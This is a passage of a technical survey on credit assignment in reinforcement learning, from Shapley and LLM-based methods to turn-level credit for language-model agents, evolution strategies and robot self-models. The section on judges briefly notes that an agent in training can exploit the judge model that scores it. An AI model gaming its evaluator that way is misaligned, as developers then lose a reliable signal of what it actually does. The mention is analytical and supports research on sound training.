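All these methods have to learn from experience that keys open doors. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use a language model that already knows. Their explanatory world model (EWM) works backwards from a finished episode:

1. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the record of the episode. For each event that needs explaining, it lists the earlier events that contributed and gives each a weight between 0 and 1.
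2. A program discards links with low weights.
3. It moves the event's reward, m, to the remaining causes in proportion to their weights, so cause c receives m × w_c / Σw.
4. It can then treat each cause as an event to explain and move the reward further back, up to a chosen depth.
5. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO learns from the moved rewards.

The total reward stays the same, and the program can reuse the explanations if the engineer later changes the rewards. PPO can still discount the moved rewards, so the method changes where discounting starts but does not remove it.

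Suppose the agent took the key, each apple was worth 1, and the whole return of 11 arrives at the end. If the model gives the ten apples and the door equal weights, each receives 1, which is correct. If each apple was worth 10 instead, the return is 101 and each event receives about 9.2, so the door gets about nine times what it earned. The weights describe how relevant an event is and are not tied to the size of its reward.

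Increasing the depth to two creates another problem, because the program moves the door's whole share of the reward back to the key. PPO credits an action only with rewards that come after it, so an agent holding the key would have no incentive to open the door, even if the total reward stays constant. RUDDER avoids this because each reward it assigns depends only on what has already happened.

Corcoll and colleagues' main test was Crafter, a survival game in which the agent needs wood to make tools and tools to collect stone. They added up the rewards for these achievements and gave the agent the total at the end of the episode. Episodes were limited to 150, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. PPO alone scored little better than random play. They also tested LaRe, an earlier method that uses a language model to help break down the return. EWM and LaRe scored similarly with the 150-step limit, but EWM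 scored about twice as high as LaRe with the 1,000-step limit.

This is good evidence that EWM can handle delayed rewards, but weaker evidence that it can find hidden causes. Each achievement was visible in the record as soon as it happened, and these runs used a depth of only one. A program with a list of the achievements could have done much of what EWM did. Corcoll and colleagues didn't test RUDDER or hindsight credit on Crafter.

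WordCraft is a better test because an agent has up to 50 attempts to combine items into a target, and many combinations are useless. When the target needed three combinations, EWM scored almost as well as a version that knew the true recipes, while LaRe barely learned and PPO did little better than chance.

The method assumes that things work as their names suggest. In a game where the key is useless and a lever opens the door, the model might credit the key. In Corcoll and colleagues' tests, EWM did worse on a film-recommendation task when they removed the titles and other names from its prompt. On a video-recommendation task with anonymous identifiers, it did worse than an agent that received a reward for each recommendation.

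Their larger gains in recommendation are weaker evidence about credit assignment. In one simulation, the average return rose from 3.8 to 13.2 because the system used a rule from EWM to block repetitive videos. In a test on a streaming service's records, a model trained with EWM matched the recorded recommendation 3.75 times as often as the baseline did. Its reward was the number of later events that the language model linked to a recommendation, so this test didn't involve moving rewards.

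### Dividing credit among actions that work together

Neither the key nor the door earns anything without the other. If an agent asks what would have happened without each one, it gets the same answer twice: the reward of 1 would have disappeared. Giving each action full credit would count the reward twice. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026; a different Li), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, solve this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members:

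φ_t = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] · [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

T is the number of actions, Z is any set of actions that excludes action t, and |Z| is its size. f(Z) is the actual return minus the return the agent would have received if a baseline policy had chosen the actions in Z. The method replaces the actions one at a time with the baseline policy's choices, records how much the return falls when it replaces action t, and averages that drop over all possible orders.

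Suppose the baseline policy leaves the key and walks past the door. If the method replaces the key action first, the return falls by 1, and replacing the door action afterwards changes nothing. If it replaces the door action first, that action accounts for the whole loss. Averaging the two cases gives each action half the credit. The Shapley value also works for the robot from the first section that sends an order twice, giving each message half the credit.

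To estimate these values, Li and colleagues rerun the episode in a simulator with a random set of actions replaced. The simulator reuses the recorded result as long as the state and action match the original episode, and draws new random events once they differ. One rerun gives an estimate for every action. The expected policy gradient is the same as in REINFORCE, so the best policy doesn't change.

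During training, the baseline is the agent's own policy, so taking the key is worth 0.5, because the policy would have taken it half the time, and opening the door is worth 0, because the policy always opens it. Li and colleagues show the baseline's effect in a 13-step task in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. With random behaviour as the baseline, every step received nearly equal credit. The steps after the door received almost none when the baseline was a policy that could navigate but ignored walls. Picking up the key received about as much credit as unlocking the door under both baselines.

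In SkillLuck, their main diagnostic, the agent's first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines the reward, while on the luck branch a coin toss does. A correct method should give the last action on the luck branch no credit. Of the methods they compared, only theirs and the advantage (the expected return of an action minus the average for that state) gave it none. Theirs was also the only one to give the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch.

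These differences affected learning only when the rewards were noisy. In a 100-step version without noise, several older methods did as well as Li and colleagues' method or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 in every reward, it beat all of them, and both REINFORCE and PPO failed. In another 100-step task where only the first action mattered, Li and colleagues' method succeeded in every run, while REINFORCE succeeded in about 58% of runs and PPO in 5%. It needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO, or half as many simulated steps counting reruns.

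On a combination lock that required up to 25 correct actions in a row, only this method still worked beyond ten actions, provided it also replayed the most informative episodes more often. But it used 16 reruns per episode on this task, and it lost its advantage when Li and colleagues compared the methods by total simulation.

The method requires a simulator that can restart from any state, which rules out most physical equipment. It also assumes that random events in different situations are independent, which can let chance affect the credits again. Suppose the simulator draws the apples' value when the agent enters the second room. If the agent leaves the key in the rerun instead of taking it, it enters the room in a different state, so the simulator draws a new value. In episodes with valuable apples, taking the key then receives a credit of 23 instead of 0.5. The credits are still correct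 on average over many episodes, but they are noisy again. This problem disappears if the simulator sets the value before the agent reaches the key.

Li and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't restrict which tasks the method can learn, since many causal models fit the same task. That is true for learning a policy, but the choice of model matters when explaining a single episode, as it did for the two clinics with identical trial results but different effects on individual patients.

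They also state that every action that causes the outcome receives some credit. Their proof shows that at least one term in the sum is not zero, but terms with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose an agent always presses the lamp's on-off button twice, which leaves the lamp off, and the baseline is not to press. Removing either press would leave the lamp on, while removing both would leave it off. Each press therefore has an effect of −1 if it is removed first and +1 if it is removed second, so its credit is 0, which is another violation of faithfulness.

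*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) marks each step as either a bookmark or not, instead of giving it a graded share of the credit. Steps without a bookmark receive no credit. The method therefore can't represent a division such as half for the key and half for the door. In problems with a small number of states, its causal test needs only counts of how often events occur, not a simulator.

### Checking a method with a useless lever

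An engineer can test any of these methods by putting a disconnected lever in the first room, having the agent pull it at random in half the episodes, and recording how much credit each pull receives. Average credit clearly different from zero indicates bias, while a large spread around an average near zero indicates the kind of noise that makes REINFORCE slow.

Three changes make the test harder. Having the agent pull the lever mostly when it takes the key will expose methods that rely on association. Showing the key on the screen in every room will expose hindsight methods that condition on too detailed an outcome, and can also cause explaining away in RUDDER. Swapping the names of the key and the lever will show whether a language model uses the evidence in the episode or only what it learned about keys in training.

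## Crediting turns and tool calls in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes text that ends in an action, such as a search or a command, and a tool returns a result. Developers often train these agents with a single reward at the end of a task, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, shows how much output that one number has to cover. A school maths problem takes one response of a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and long tasks can exceed 100 turns and 500,000 tokens.

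### How GRPO spreads one reward over a whole attempt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train these agents. The model attempts the same task G times, and each attempt i gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = R_i − (1/G) Σ R_j

Many versions also divide this by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token the model wrote in attempt i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix a bug and must choose at turn 3 which file to edit.

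| Attempt | File chosen at turn 3 | What happened next | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Fixed the bug | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Right | Broke another function at turn 40 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Wrong | Did 60 turns of competent work | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Wrong | Noticed a failing test at turn 30 and switched files | 1 | +0.5 |

In attempt 3, the competent turns get the same penalty as the wrong choice. In attempt 4, the wrong choice gets the same reward as the test that revealed the mistake. On average across these four attempts, choosing the right file gets no more credit than choosing the wrong one.

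Like REINFORCE, GRPO assigns credit that points in the right direction on average but is very noisy. If the right file leads to success 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%, the agent needs about 100 attempts to measure this difference with a standard error of 0.1, but a group often has only eight. Training can still work because it pools many tasks and updates, but a hundred-turn attempt contains many choices that each need this much data. Zhang also describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained this way settled into repeating the same safe actions. This finding comes from one research group, so it may not happen generally.

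### Restoring the state before a turn

A more direct approach is to return to turn 3 and try the other file. Zhang defines the credit for a turn as

Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′) | z, ρ], with a′ drawn from q

Here a is the action the agent took and a′ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution q. The state z is everything just before the turn that could affect what follows. The protocol ρ specifies which policy continues the run and for how long, how the checker grades the result, and where the random numbers come from. Both actions are interventions, so there is no confounding. Zhang proves that if a run with a and a run with a′ start from the same z and follow the same ρ, the average difference in their rewards is an unbiased estimate of Δ.

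The answer is correct only for the chosen q and ρ. If the agent never runs tests after turn 3, the choice of file may change its chance of success by 0.5. If it always runs them, it will usually recover from a wrong choice, so the effect may be only 0.05.

Restoring z means restoring files, databases, browser sessions and running programs as well as the conversation. Software work suits this well. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that a saved version of the code and its environment can bring a repository back to a known state. An email sent to a customer or an order placed on a live website can't be undone this way.

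Even the model's own state is hard to restore exactly. A language model stores intermediate calculations for the text it has already processed. If a program feeds in the same text again instead of reusing those calculations, small rounding differences can change which token the model picks next. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compared credit estimates from the two methods. They differed in 33.8% of cases, but estimates from two exact resumptions also differed in 15.1%. Only 3.9% of the re-fed estimates had the opposite sign. The differences disappeared in a smaller test with software that does the arithmetic identically every time, so engineers can fix this problem, which is usually less serious than an unrestored database.

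### What text logs leave undetermined

Without restoration, it may be impossible to tell from logs even whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden fair coin toss determines the action, the log's text is always the same, and the reward is always 1.

For example, suppose an agent looks after a server. It restarts the server when a memory gauge shows that the memory is full, and otherwise leaves it alone. The log doesn't record the gauge reading. The server works afterwards every time. The log is the same in the two worlds below, which differ only in what would have happened if the agent had made the other choice.

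| Memory | Agent's choice | Logged result | Other choice, world 1 | Other choice, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Restart | Works | Fails | Works |
| Free | Leave alone | Works | Works | Fails |

In world 1, always restarting would succeed every time and never restarting would succeed half the time, so the average effect of a restart is +1/2. In world 2, these success rates are swapped, so the effect is −1/2. No method that uses only the logged text, actions and rewards can distinguish these worlds, however many episodes it has.

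If the log contains the model's complete input and the model picks its tokens using independent random numbers, Schulte and Poupart's argument about online agents applies to choices made on the same input. The server's hidden state then only makes outcomes more variable, so Zhang's conclusion that partial observability prevents identification as well as adding noise is too strong in this case.

Two attempts rarely reach turn 30 with identical text, so the log seldom contains different choices for the same input to compare. GiGPO, a method from 2025, compares what followed when attempts do reach matching states. This needs no extra runs, but it can't compare choices at a state that occurs only once.

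### Branching from a shared point

Branching methods run several continuations from one saved point so that their outcomes can be compared. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) calculates how much compute this saves. If the shared part uses C_p and each continuation uses C_c, then K separate attempts use K(C_p + C_c), while K branches use C_p + K·C_c. In a 100-turn task, four branches from turn 80 therefore take 160 turns instead of 400, while four branches from turn 3 take 391.

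Chance events after the branch also increase the number of samples needed. Suppose one search query leads to success 55% of the time and another 45%. If the two continuations use separate random numbers, their outcomes will differ in about half of all pairs, mostly by chance. It takes about 130 pairs to identify the better query with 95% reliability.

In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise by giving both continuations the same random numbers. A language model can sample a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. Their method, TWICE, labels each random number by episode, turn, line and position, so a longer query doesn't shift the numbers that later turns use. If changing the query makes little difference, the two runs tend to produce the same text and end in a tie. In the ideal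 case, where outcomes differ only when the query matters, the example above needs 29 pairs instead of 130.

Surio and colleagues used TWICE to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model gave exactly the right answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. Doubling GRPO's attempts raised its score only to 38.1%, even though this used more tokens than TWICE. In the closest comparison, branches with separate random numbers scored 40.3% for the same number of tokens as TWICE. Sharing random numbers also reduced the proportion of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%.

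This is strong evidence for sharing random numbers, but each task allowed at most four searches, far fewer than a hundred turns. The tools must also return the same result for the same request, or chance will still affect later turns differently. Although the average credit doesn't depend on how the random numbers produce tokens, the result for a single episode can, as it did for individual patients in the two clinics.

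Branching at every point takes too much compute, so methods branch at only some points, and the choice of points can bias the credit. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses hindsight scores to pick promising alternatives, then corrects for that selection. TWICE makes a similar correction by dividing each result by the probability of running that branch, so a turn with a 20% chance of being tested counts five times as much when it is tested.

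### Letting a judge choose what to test

A judge is a language model that reads a finished attempt and scores its turns. This takes little compute and doesn't require restoring earlier states, but because the judge sees how the attempt ended, it may score a turn poorly for missing something the agent couldn't have known at the time. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) adds that judges can be inaccurate, that they become less reliable as the agent's behaviour changes, and that the agent can exploit them.

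Their method, PROVER, uses a judge only to decide what to test:

1. The judge compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks a short run of turns that may explain the difference.
2. The system restores the states just before and just after those turns and runs K new continuations from each.
3. It subtracts the success rate before the turns from the success rate after them.
4. If the result is positive, it adds a multiple of it to the GRPO advantage of those turns.

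PROVER's average score across a household game, a shopping site and a search task was 9.91% higher than GRPO's with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.12% higher with a 4-billion-parameter one. It also averaged higher than a version of GRPO with the same number of extra attempts and a method that used the same judge model's scores directly, so the gain did not come only from extra computation or from having a judge.

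Step 4 biases the credit upwards because it discards negative estimates but keeps positive ones that arise by chance. Suppose a run of turns has no effect, the success rate is 50% at both points, and K is 4. The measured difference will be positive 36% of the time, and the average bonus before the multiplier will be 0.14 instead of 0. Running more continuations or keeping the negative estimates would reduce this bias.

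The environment's messages can also replace a judge. In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) give a step less credit when the environment replies "Nothing happens" and more when it reports an opened door or a collected object. This rule also counts opening an irrelevant drawer as progress. Their agent did well in the household game, but they took the competing methods' scores from other papers, so the methods were not compared under matched conditions.

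### Measuring progress without running alternatives

A learned critic can credit each turn with the resulting change in predicted reward, much as RUDDER does, but it has to learn to make these predictions from very long texts with only one reward each. PPO, which uses a critic, averaged 34.9% in Surio and colleagues' comparison, below GRPO.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid training a critic. They use a frozen copy of the original model and measure how likely it finds the correct answer after each tool call. Let d_k be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

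δ_k = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

Suppose d falls from 4.1 to 4.0 after a search that lists links, and then to 1.1 when the agent opens one of them. The search gets a credit of 0.02 and opening the page gets 1.29, although the agent couldn't have opened the page without the search. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and those of the next two calls. If the two calls after opening the page add nothing, the search now gets 0.43 and opening the page gets 0.53.

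The number of calls in this average is a proximity prior, and changing it had a large effect on the agent's score. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, the agent scored 30.0% without this credit, 35.6% with the best number of calls and 28.9% with the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four search benchmarks to 34.0%, compared with 29.5% for GRPO, and a 30-billion-parameter model's to 38.1%, compared with 32.5%. Both methods used the same models, data and tools. TRACE's credits are still predictions, not measured effects. If a search tool happens to return the right page for a poor query, the query gets the credit. The method also needs a short, known answer, which most software tasks don't have.

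### Looking back over successes and failures

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using the turns that the agent itself considers important. When the agent's record grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites these turns. The system then matches similar turns across attempts at the same task. A turn cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones gets extra credit. A turn cited only in failed attempts can get a larger penalty, and one cited in both kinds of attempt gets the ordinary GRPO advantage.

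With a 32-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit scored 47.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and GRPO scored 33.3%. Part of this gain may come from the summaries, because a method with summaries but no credit for individual turns scored 36.9%. The remaining 10 points or so would then come from crediting turns. Citing random turns instead of the ones the agent chose lowered the score to 38.6%, so the choice of turns matters.

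These results are averages over three training runs, but the test set has only 83 questions, so the 5.6-point lead over the best competing method is about five questions. Credit is also based on association, so if agents check an answer only after finding a good one, successful attempts will cite the check more often even if it contributes nothing.

The table compares three of these results with their closest controls. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks and models differ.

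| Method | GRPO | Closest control | Score with turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surio and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 37.4 | 40.3 (branches with separate random numbers) | 42.7 |
| Tao and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 29.5 | 29.5 (GRPO itself) | 34.0 |
| Yin and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 33.3 | 36.9 (summaries without turn credit) | 47.0 |

Of the 42 papers Zhang checked in detail, only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget between methods, and only 10 repeated the training to measure how much the results varied. It is reasonable to conclude that crediting turns helps small and medium-sized models on search tasks, but the evidence doesn't establish which family of methods is best or how well any of them works over hundreds of turns.

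### Memories that matter many tasks later

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can take an action in one episode that helps only in a later one. All the methods above stop at the end of the episode, so they can't credit that action.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, train a small program to decide when an agent should retrieve, merge or delete memories. Each decision gets credit from the task in which it occurs. This suits retrieval, which helps with the current task, but the paper acknowledges that merging and deleting may help later tasks without receiving credit for it.

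*VitaBench* (Yu and Hu, 2026) measures the disadvantage of looking only a short way ahead. Over 120 episodes, its simulated agent repeatedly decides whether to keep a memory exactly, compress it, merge it with related ones or delete it. The simulator makes restored-state comparisons that span episodes by saving the state before a decision, applying each option to that state, and replaying the same future.

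The benchmark's own settings show how the best choice can change. Suppose a memory takes up 400 tokens, and someone asks for an exact detail from it 50 episodes later. A correct answer is worth 8. Storage costs 0.00025 per token per episode, and compression shrinks the memory to 35% of its size but leaves only a 40% chance of answering correctly. Counting storage and the answer alone, the totals are:

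| Decision | Value after 1 episode | Value after 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep exactly | −0.10 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Compress | −0.04 | 3.2 − 1.75 = 1.45 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 |

A learner will delete the memory if it looks one episode ahead, but keep it if it looks 50 ahead. The best action over 5 episodes differed from the best action over all 120 in 60.2% of situations in the benchmark's first set of tasks and 56.5% in its second.

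Yu and Hu then trained the same kind of policy with different amounts of future credit. It scored 208.2 with credit from the full horizon and 55.5 with credit from only the next episode. The second score is far below the 170.1 that a fixed rule of compressing everything scored in the benchmark's main comparison. A version that branched at only the most sensitive half of the decisions, with three sampled futures each, scored 216.3, so testing every decision wasn't necessary.

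The size of this gap depends on the prices, delays and success rates that Yu and Hu chose for the simulator. Its direction is easier to trust, because any immediate penalty followed by a later benefit will mislead a short-sighted learner in the same way.

Their experiments also show why the protocol ρ belongs in the definition of credit. Calculating credits as if the agent would keep every other memory in exact form made deleting and compressing look too safe. In a version of the task with higher costs, a policy trained on those credits scored 65.5. Recalculating the credits with the agent's current policy making the later decisions raised the score to 112.0.

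### What a credit claim should declare

Zhang sorts credit claims into four levels of evidence. The strongest evidence comes from restoring a state and running the alternatives. The second level is comparisons in logged data, provided that no hidden confounder remains and both choices occurred in similar situations. The third is alternatives that a model only imagines, and the weakest is scores or predictions that don't compare alternatives. A method at any level can improve training, but an engineer shouldn't describe a prediction as a measured effect.

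Zhang also proposes a standard card on which researchers would declare what their credit means. Independent researchers have not yet tested the card, but its questions are useful. The table lists answers to them for one method that runs alternatives and one that doesn't.

| What to declare | Jung and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of credit, and what it is compared with | A run of turns, compared with what the current policy would do instead | A tool call and its result, compared with the record just before it |
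| State held fixed | Conversation and environment, both restored | None; the method reads the text of one attempt |
| Source of the evidence | New runs | A frozen model's predictions |
| What happens afterwards | The current policy continues to the end of the task | The next two calls count, and the final reward counts near the end |
| Repetitions | K runs from each of two points | One prediction after each call |
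| Use in training | Positive estimates add to the GRPO advantage | All estimates, positive or negative, add to the GRPO advantage |

A team that can only predict credit for most turns can still check its predictions on a sample. It can restore the state before each of a few dozen turns, run the alternative actions several times, and count how often the predicted credit has the same sign as the measured difference in outcome. It should also repeat some runs with the same action to see how much disagreement comes from noise alone.

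## Finding which of the agent's own parameters matter

Once an agent knows that choosing the right file earned the reward, it still has to change itself to make that choice more often. Structural credit assignment is the problem of finding which of its parameters to change, and in which direction. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) names backpropagation as the standard algorithm for this problem.

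### Two ways to credit two weights

Suppose a robot's controller multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a second weight w₂ to get a motor command y. With x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the command is 1. The reward is R = −(y − 2)², so the best command is 2 and the current reward is −1.

Backpropagation calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the reward changes with each weight. It works backwards from the reward:

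1. The reward changes with the command at a rate of −2(y − 2) = 2.
2. The command changes with w₂ at a rate of w₁x = 0.5, so the reward changes with w₂ at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1.
3. The command changes with w₁ at a rate of w₂x = 2, so the reward changes with w₁ at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4.

The gradient is (4, 1), so a small change to w₁ has four times the effect of the same change to w₂. Increasing each weight by 0.1 times its gradient makes w₁ 0.9 and w₂ 2.1. This raises the command to 1.89 and the reward to about −0.01.

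One backward pass gives the gradient for every weight in a network, but it requires a formula for each step between the weights and the reward, and real environments rarely provide one. The policy gradient avoids this requirement by using the reward only as a multiplier, so backpropagation passes through the agent's network but not its environment.

Weight perturbation estimates how each weight affects reward without needing a formula for that effect. The agent moves all its weights at random, measures the change in reward, and correlates that change with each weight's movement. If every weight moves up or down by 0.01, the estimate for a weight is the change in reward divided by that weight's movement.

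| Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Change in reward | Estimate for w₁ | Estimate for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.0496 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.0296 | 2.96 | −2.96 |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.0304 | 3.04 | −3.04 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.0504 | 5.04 | 5.04 |

The averages are 4.00 and 1.00, which match the gradient. But the estimate for w₂ from any single trial is about 5 or −3 instead of 1, because one trial can't separate the effect of w₂ from that of w₁.

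### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

Every extra weight adds its own effect to the noise in all the other estimates. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the exact size of the error when the perturbations come from a normal distribution and the reward is locally linear. For d weights and N trials, the expected squared error, summed over all the weights, is

((d + 1)/N) × ‖gradient‖²

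where ‖gradient‖² is the sum of the squared gradients. An agent therefore needs about as many trials as it has weights before the error is as small as the gradient itself. For a model with 7 billion weights, that means 7 billion trials per update.

*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) compares weight perturbation with backpropagation in a network with about 80,000 weights that learns to recognise handwritten digits. After ten passes through the training images, backpropagation reached 97.4% accuracy and perturbation 90.2%. Perturbation eventually reached about 97%, after about 450,000 updates, or 75,000 passes at the largest batch size. At least in this shallow network, the noise from perturbation made learning much slower but did not prevent high accuracy. In networks with five hidden layers, perturbation was less stable and did not match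 backpropagation.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies (ES) apply the same idea to a population of perturbed copies. A common version repeats four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise σε_i to the weights of copy i, where each entry of ε_i comes from a standard normal distribution.
2. Measure the reward R_i of each copy.
3. Subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a score Z_i.
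4. Change the original weights by (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i, where α is the step size.

Until recently, most researchers expected evolution strategies (ES) to fail for large models. *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* (2019) described backpropagation as the only method known to work at scale. Earlier ES studies had used 10,000 or more perturbed copies of networks with at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used only 30 copies to train all the weights of models with up to 8 billion. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, ES raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best result from PPO or GRPO.

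The size of ES's lead over GRPO is doubtful. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% with ES and at most 14.8% with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, obtained 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO on the same model, which suggests that the first study's GRPO baseline was weak. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. In Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ES scored higher in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.2 points, when it ran for 300 steps. The two methods are therefore roughly comparable on these tasks, and ES still does far better than the noise formula predicts.

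The formula itself is correct. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, each update moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The model still improves because most of those directions barely affect its performance. In their analysis, the random movement lowers the expected reward by

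(α²/2N) × total curvature

where the total curvature adds up how sharply the reward bends downwards in every direction. Adding a billion weights that make no difference would increase the noise, but not the curvature, so it would cost nothing.

Dailey and colleagues also found that a model can keep improving while all 30 perturbed copies score worse than the original, because step 3 compares the copies only with one another. If the original scores 60% and the copies score between 50% and 56%, the copies at 56% still moved in better directions than those at 50%. Smaller perturbations produced some copies that beat the original, but training was slower because small irregularities in the scores hid the differences between directions.

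Pretraining explains much of this success. Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) added random noise to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that the larger the model, the larger the share of perturbations that improved its performance on a task. Around untrained weights, good solutions were extremely rare. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, 2025) did train a language model from scratch with ES, but found that this required large populations and used up to 1,048,576 copies. Their model used only integer arithmetic, which suits ES because ES needs no derivatives.

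ES can improve a model without identifying which weights matter. Hoy and colleagues found that ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far in total as GRPO did. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES left only 2–4% almost unchanged. Most of the ES movement was a random walk, whose expected length after T steps is α√(dT/N). For their model, with about 4 billion weights (d), 400 steps (T), 30 copies (N) and α = 0.00075, this formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. So a large change to a weight during ES is not evidence that the weight matters.

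The drift can also damage other abilities. After training on four tasks in turn, Hoy and colleagues' ES model had lost 3.7 points on a general-knowledge test, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. But on an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on an older task fall by about 10% with ES, and it kept falling after performance on the new task had stopped improving.

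If an engineer can find the important weights, perturbing only those should reduce the noise. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) reports that perturbing a single layer often worked at least as well as perturbing the whole model. A layer's importance depends partly on the learning method, since importance was much less concentrated in one layer under gradient training.

In *Coverage, Not Credit*, Ge (2026) tried to use failed attempts to decide which parts of the agent to perturb most. The agent had four modules, one each for planning, selecting a tool, calling it and writing the answer. On the training tasks, giving more perturbations to the module blamed for failures brought no detectable gain over dividing them equally. Giving them all to a randomly chosen module in each round lowered the average success rate by 7.4 percentage points. Targeting the blamed module helped in one test on unseen functions,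 but dividing perturbations equally is the safer default when there are only a few modules.

### Parameters that a gradient misses

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes from the current values. Suppose both weights in the robot's controller are 0. The command is then 0, and changing either weight alone leaves it at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0). Yet setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 2 would give the best possible reward.

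Larger perturbations may not solve this. If each weight moves up or down by 1, the reward rises from −4 to −1 when they move in the same direction and falls to −9 when they move in opposite directions. The estimate for each weight, averaged over the four combinations, is still 0, so the agent has to compare the combinations themselves.

A parameter can also have a backup, just as each copy of an order does when a robot sends it twice. In an example from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), a network adds two inputs and caps their sum at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting only one to 0 doesn't change the output.

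When the output saturates, the gradient understates a parameter's effect. If the output is 1 − e^(−5w), raising w from 0 to 1 increases it by 0.993, but the gradient at w = 1 is only 0.034. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses these numbers for an input feature and recovers the 0.993 by averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to 1.

These errors are common in real networks. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient-based estimates with the measured effects of intervening on connections inside a language model and found poor agreement (R² = 0.27). *AtP* (2024) reports that such estimates miss some components because of saturation and others because of cancellation, where a component's direct effect opposes its effect through later layers.

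Direct interventions can also give conflicting results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases where replacing any one component's activity with its activity from another run reverses a decision, but removing that component does not. An engineer who only removes components one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

A weight's size does not reliably show whether the weight matters, so it cannot replace these tests. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that a few individual weights are critical in the OLMo models, but found that removing the largest weights from a Gemma model did no harm.

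### Robots that learn their own bodies

A robot can't change the length of its leg, and may have no sensor that measures it. It has to infer such properties from the results of its movements. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated this with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no information about how its parts fitted together. It learned in cycles:

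1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. It searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way.
3. It looked for a new movement about which the 15 simulations disagreed most. This is a practical substitute for calculating expected information gain.
4. It made that movement, added the result to its data, and returned to step 2.

After 16 movements, the robot used its best simulation to work out a way of walking, then walked that way with its real body. The simulation let it test gaits without risking a fall.

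When the robot chose its own movements, it found the correct arrangement of its parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random and used similar amounts of computation. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance. A second test gives stronger evidence that choosing movements helps. The engineers removed part of one leg, and the robot estimated the leg's new length starting from its earlier model. The average error was 2.2 centimetres when the robot chose its movements, and 5.6 and 4.6 centimetres for the two random versions.

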